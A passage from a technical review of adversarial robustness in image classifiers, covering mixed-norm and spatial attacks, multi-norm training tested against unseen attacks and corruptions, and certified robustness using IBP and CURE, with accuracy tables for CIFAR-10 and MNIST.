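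These extra images don't help the attacker against a linear classifier. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of the input values, so the effect of a mixed change is a weighted average of the effects of its two parts at full budget, and no split does better than the stronger part alone. If the best ℓ∞ change lowers the score by 10 and the best ℓ1 change lowers it by 6, an even split lowers it by 8. The same argument holds for a network that is linear throughout both balls around an image. For ℓ1 and ℓ∞, the mixtures form exactly the convex hull that E-AT's geometry relies on, so a test with mixed attacks also tests how well that geometry applies to a real network.

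Mixing perturbation types can make a large difference for a non-linear classifier. Tramèr and Boneh prove this with their toy problem of one strong feature and d weak ones. In this version, the strong feature has the right sign 97.7% of the time, each weak feature is shifted by 2/√d towards the true class, and the budgets are 3/√d for ℓ∞ and 3 for ℓ1. The classifier multiplies the sign of the strong feature by 3 and adds a weighted sum of the weak features that averages 4 in favour of the true class.

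- The ℓ∞ attacker cannot flip the strong feature but can lower the weak sum by 6.
- The ℓ1 attacker can flip the strong feature, which turns +3 into −3, but has too little budget left to move the weak sum much.

In both cases the classifier is right if the weak sum started above about 3, which is true of roughly two thirds of inputs. The mixed attacker uses two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget to cancel the average shift of the weak features and one third of the ℓ1 budget to set the strong feature to 0. The attacked input then carries no information about its class, so no classifier can be right more than half the time.

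Rotations and translations are more dangerous in a mixture because their damage isn't proportional to the budget used. In the toy problem, Tramèr and Boneh place the features on a grid and treat a rotation or translation as moving the strong feature to one of N nearby positions, where a linear classifier gives it less weight. If the most damaging position is adjacent, the attacker needs only a small fraction of the spatial budget to reach it.

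Their proof constructs an input with a score of 1.1 in favour of the true class, scaled so that noise using the full ℓ∞ budget removes exactly 1. Moving the strong feature to a neighbouring position also removes 1. Either attack alone leaves a score of 0.1, so the answer stays correct. The mixed attacker uses 2/N of the spatial budget for the move and the remaining fraction, 1 − 2/N, of the noise budget, where N is the number of possible translations. With translations of up to three pixels in each direction, N is 49, so the move uses about 4% of the spatial budget. The move still removes 1 and the noise removes 0.96, so the score falls to −0.86 and the answer is wrong.

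### How much mixing lowers measured accuracy

Tramèr and Boneh ran mixed attacks on models they had trained with MAX on both kinds of change. For ℓ∞ with ℓ1, their attack alternated between updating the two changes. For ℓ∞ with rotation and translation, it drew random rotations of up to 30β degrees and shifts of up to 3β pixels, ran an ℓ∞ attack with the remaining budget on each, and kept the worst result. The table gives accuracies in percent on 1,000 test images.

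| Dataset | Kinds of change | Union | Mixed | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, rotation and translation | 65.7 | 56.0 | 9.7 |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, rotation and translation | 83.8 | 62.6 | 21.2 |

The MNIST model had 98.9% clean accuracy, 89.6% under ℓ∞ attacks and 85.6% under rotations and translations, but attacks that combined the two broke a further fifth of the test images. The true accuracies against mixtures with rotation may be even lower, because the mixed attack sampled rotations at random, whereas the unmixed spatial attack tried all of them.

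Tramèr and Boneh treat the 3.1-point drop in accuracy from mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations as no real gain for the attack, consistent with the argument for linear classifiers. That reading is plausible but a little generous. If both tests used the same images, 31 more of them failed, which is too many to be sampling error. Some may have failed only because the mixed attack was an extra attempt, just as extra restarts break a few more images. The measurement also predates ℓ1-APGD and uses half the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A network is less likely to stay linear across a larger ball, so mixtures might do more damage at the full budget.

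An affine attacker is still limited because it splits one budget between two perturbations, whereas the composite attacks in CARBEN apply every perturbation at full strength.

### Attacks outside the set

A union test covers only the kinds of change that the evaluator chose. Croce and Hein measured what happens beyond it by testing CIFAR-10 models on eight attacks that none of them had seen in training. Three of the attacks alter a limited set of pixels without limiting how far each may move:

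- ℓ0 changes up to 18 pixels anywhere in the image.
- Patches overwrite a square of 5×5 pixels.
- Frames overwrite a border one pixel wide.

The other five attacks optimize a visible effect to fool the model: fog, snow, Gabor noise, elastic distortion and ℓ∞ changes to JPEG coefficients. Each column of the table shows one model, named after its training. All are WideResNet-28-10s except the one with perceptual training, which is a ResNet-50. The figures are percent accuracies on 1,000 images, and the last row counts an image only if the model classified it correctly under all eight attacks.

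| Attack | Ordinary training | ℓ∞ only | ℓ2 only | ℓ1 only | Perceptual | MAX | E-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 0.1 | 7.3 | 13.2 | 40.9 | 23.3 | 35.1 | 39.5 |
| Patches | 8.1 | 21.6 | 25.0 | 41.3 | 37.9 | 34.6 | 37.7 |
| Frames | 2.6 | 26.2 | 17.7 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 32.7 | 30.5 |
| Fog | 47.3 | 36.0 | 44.9 | 35.6 | 53.5 | 34.5 | 34.8 |
| Snow | 3.9 | 35.9 | 22.1 | 20.6 | 25.6 | 35.0 | 33.4 |
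| Gabor | 35.0 | 52.5 | 43.5 | 41.2 | 41.8 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| Elastic | 0.2 | 59.4 | 56.6 | 53.3 | 53.5 | 58.5 | 58.6 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 5.1 | 14.0 | 25.5 | 13.7 | 33.5 | 38.7 |
| Average | 12.2 | 30.5 | 29.6 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 39.7 | 40.4 |
| All eight | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 15.3 | 15.9 |

Training on several norms nearly doubled the accuracy against all eight attacks, from 8.6% for the best single-norm model to 15.9% for E-AT. The gap is well beyond sampling error. All five multi-norm methods beat every single-norm model, and the lowest of the five, AVG, reached 10.9%. E-AT also beat the perceptually trained model, which is designed to resist unseen attacks, but the two models have different architectures, so that comparison is less clear.

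The table suggests why. Among the single-norm models, the ℓ1 model did best against ℓ0, patches and JPEG, and the ℓ∞ model did best against frames, snow, Gabor noise and elastic distortion. A multi-norm model comes close to the better of the two on most of these attacks, so it avoids the very low scores that hurt the single-norm models. Fog is the exception, where the E-AT model scored 34.8% and a network with no robustness training scored 47.3%.

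Even so, only 15.9% of images were classified correctly both without an attack and under each of the eight attacks. The same training recipe gave 46.4% accuracy against the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, so accuracy was less than half as high against the unseen attacks as against the seen ones. Croce and Hein chose the strengths of the five visual effects so that the models would show different levels of robustness, and weaker or stronger settings would raise or lower the 15.9%. MultiRobustBench, which uses a wider set of attacks, reaches the same broad conclusion.

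Small differences in union accuracy over the three norms didn't predict performance on unseen attacks. On this architecture, MSD had slightly higher union accuracy than E-AT (46.9% vs. 46.4%) but lower accuracy against the eight unseen attacks (12.9% vs. 15.9%).

### RAMP on unseen attacks and ordinary corruptions

Jiang and Singh ran a similar test on RAMP, using six unseen attacks. They left out patches and frames and halved the ℓ0 budget (to 9 pixels) and the JPEG budget, so their scores are higher than those of Croce and Hein and not comparable with them. They also measured accuracy on common corruptions, such as noise, blur and weather effects, which are not optimized to fool the model. All the networks are WideResNet-28-10s except the one in the last row, a separate model designed for corruptions.

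| Training | Common corruptions (%) | Average of six attacks (%) | All six attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 only | 78.2 | 46.9 | 12.8 |
| ℓ2 only | 77.2 | 47.5 | 16.2 |
| ℓ∞ only | 73.4 | 46.2 | 19.1 |
| E-AT | 71.5 | 49.4 | 21.9 |
| MAX | 71.0 | 49.6 | 24.4 |
| RAMP | 75.5 | 50.9 | 26.1 |
| Winninghand | 91.1 | 42.7 | 0.0 |

RAMP had the highest accuracy against all six attacks, and its lead was larger on a ResNet-18, with 25.9% versus 20.6% for MAX and 18.8% for E-AT. The multi-norm models again beat the specialists, but the order of the specialists reversed, with the ℓ1 model going from best in the eight-attack test to worst here. Much of this is due to the smaller ℓ0 and JPEG budgets, which raised the ℓ∞ model's accuracy from 7.3% to 55.5% under ℓ0 and from 5.1% to 33.4% under JPEG, the two attacks that had hurt it most. Which single norm transfers best therefore depends on which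 unseen attacks an evaluator picks.

Jiang and Singh call the combination of these two abilities "universal robustness", but their model still fails on about three quarters of images. On common corruptions, RAMP is about 4 points better than E-AT and MAX but worse than the models trained only on ℓ1 or ℓ2. Croce and Hein found no clear benefit on corruptions, where their multi-norm models scored between 71.3% and 73.6% and their network without robustness training scored 71.6%. Winninghand has 91.1% accuracy on corruptions but 0% against the six attacks together, which shows that accuracy under random damage is a poor guide to robustness against deliberate attacks.

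Similarly, in a 2025 test by Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, models trained on a single norm kept almost no accuracy against the 12 attacks together.

### Proving that no attack exists

The attack-based union accuracies are upper bounds on true robust accuracy, because even the best adaptive attacks can miss an adversarial example. A certificate is a mathematical proof that a model classifies an image correctly under every change in a threat model, and certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier finds such a proof. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because a verifier can fail to find a proof for a safe image. For one model and one set of budgets, the true robust accuracy lies between these two bounds.

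The simplest verifier uses interval bound propagation (IBP). It starts with the range of each input value, works out the range of each number in the next layer, and continues to the output. If the lowest possible score of the true class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the verifier certifies the image.

IBP can fail to certify a safe image. For example, a network has two inputs, both 0.5, and an ℓ∞ attacker may change each by up to 0.1. The network computes a = x₁ + x₂ and b = max(0, x₁ − x₂), then gives "cat" the score a and "dog" the score 2b + 0.5. Each input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so a is at least 0.8 and b is at most 0.2. The lowest cat score is 0.8 and the highest dog score is 0.9, so IBP can't certify the image. But the cat score is 0.8 only when both inputs are 0.4, and the dog score is 0.9 only when x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.4. These can't happen together,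 and the cat score is always at least 0.1 higher than the dog score. IBP can't rule out the impossible combination because it tracks each number's range separately. In a deep network, the resulting errors build up from layer to layer.

To certify a union, a verifier has to certify the image for every norm in it. Croce and Hein found a shortcut in 2020. They proved that a classifier robust in an ℓ1 ball and an ℓ∞ ball is automatically robust in some ℓp ball for every p in between, with radius

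$$\left(\varepsilon_\infty^{\,p}+\frac{(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_\infty)^p}{(d-1)^{p-1}}\right)^{1/p}$$

The ℓ2 radius behind E-AT's geometry is the case p = 2. Two certificates cover every norm with p ≥ 1, but the guaranteed radius can be small, only about 0.06 for p = 3 at the standard CIFAR-10 budgets. Their training method adds a penalty that pushes the network towards provable robustness in several norms at once, but they wrote in 2022 that it works only for small networks and relatively small radii.

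### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) introduces CURE, a family of methods for training networks that a verifier can certify as robust under several norms. Running IBP over a whole ball during training gives very loose bounds, so CURE first searches a slightly smaller ball for an adversarial example and then propagates only a small box around it. This training step gives no guarantee by itself, so a separate, more precise verifier certifies the finished network.

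CURE trains on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 using three ideas from attack-based training. CURE-Max uses whichever norm gives the higher loss, as MAX does. CURE-Scratch adds a term that pulls the bounds for the two norms closer together, and mixes in useful parts of ordinary training, as RAMP does. CURE-Finetune starts from a network already trained for ℓ∞ certification and applies the same bound-matching term for a fifth as many epochs.

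The table gives certified accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10 for a seven-layer convolutional network, with budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 1 for ℓ1.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| ℓ2 only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| CURE-Max | 51.5 | 33.9 | 19.5 | 21.6 | 16.8 |
| CURE-Scratch | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
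| CURE-Finetune | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

The highest certified union accuracy is 29.3%. The abstract's figure of 25.8% for CIFAR-10 is the improvement over the ℓ∞-trained network, from 3.5% to 29.3%, although it is worded like an accuracy. Matching the bounds accounts for most of the gain over CURE-Max. It raised certified union accuracy from 16.8% to 23.6%, and adding the parts of ordinary training raised it to 26.3%. Certified robustness comes with lower clean accuracy. CURE-Finetune misclassifies about 60% of unmodified images, compared with about 6% for a network without robustness training.

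### The gap between certified and attack-based accuracy

RAMP's attack-based union accuracy of 53.3% is 24 points above CURE-Finetune's certified 29.3%. The budgets match for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 but not for ℓ1, where RAMP's is 12 and CURE's is 1. An ℓ1 budget of 1 is only enough to move a single colour value from 0 to 1. Raising CURE's budget to 12 could not raise its certified accuracy, so the gap would be at least as large with matching budgets.

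RAMP's network, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with extra data, is also far larger than CURE's seven-layer network. The gap is 15 points against RAMP's ResNet-18, which reached 44.6% union accuracy without extra data.

At CURE-Finetune's own budgets, loose proofs explain at most 11 of the 24 points, because its true union accuracy can't exceed its clean accuracy of 40.2%. The other 13 or more come from the network itself, which is less accurate under attack than RAMP's because CURE trained it to be easy to verify. RAMP's network has no published certificate in Jiang and Singh's tests. AutoAttack's record on adversarially trained models suggests that 53.3% is close to RAMP's true union accuracy, but failed attacks can't prove it.

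The comparison is more misleading on MNIST, where the budgets differ more. CURE-Scratch has a certified union accuracy of 70.5%, while Maini and colleagues reported an attack-based accuracy of 58.4% for MSD. For the same model and budgets, certified accuracy can't exceed attack-based accuracy. CURE's figure is higher because its ℓ2 budget is 1 instead of 2 and its ℓ1 budget is 2 instead of 10.

Jiang and colleagues say certified training is hard to extend to ℓ1 mainly because ℓ1 verification has looser bounds, needs more computation and has less mature tools. CURE also uses an ℓ∞ box to propagate ℓ2 changes, which makes the ℓ2 bounds looser than they need to be.

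A certificate also covers only the changes that the verifier checked. Jiang and colleagues tested whether certified training for several norms carries over to other changes, again counting only images with a proof. On CIFAR-10, average certified accuracy over three combinations of small rotations, shearing, scaling and brightness or contrast changes was 28.1% for the ℓ∞-trained network and 34.9% for the best CURE variant, which trains on a weighted sum of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 losses. Against patches of 2×2 pixels, certified accuracy was 0.0% for both single-norm networks and 16.0% for the best CURE variant.
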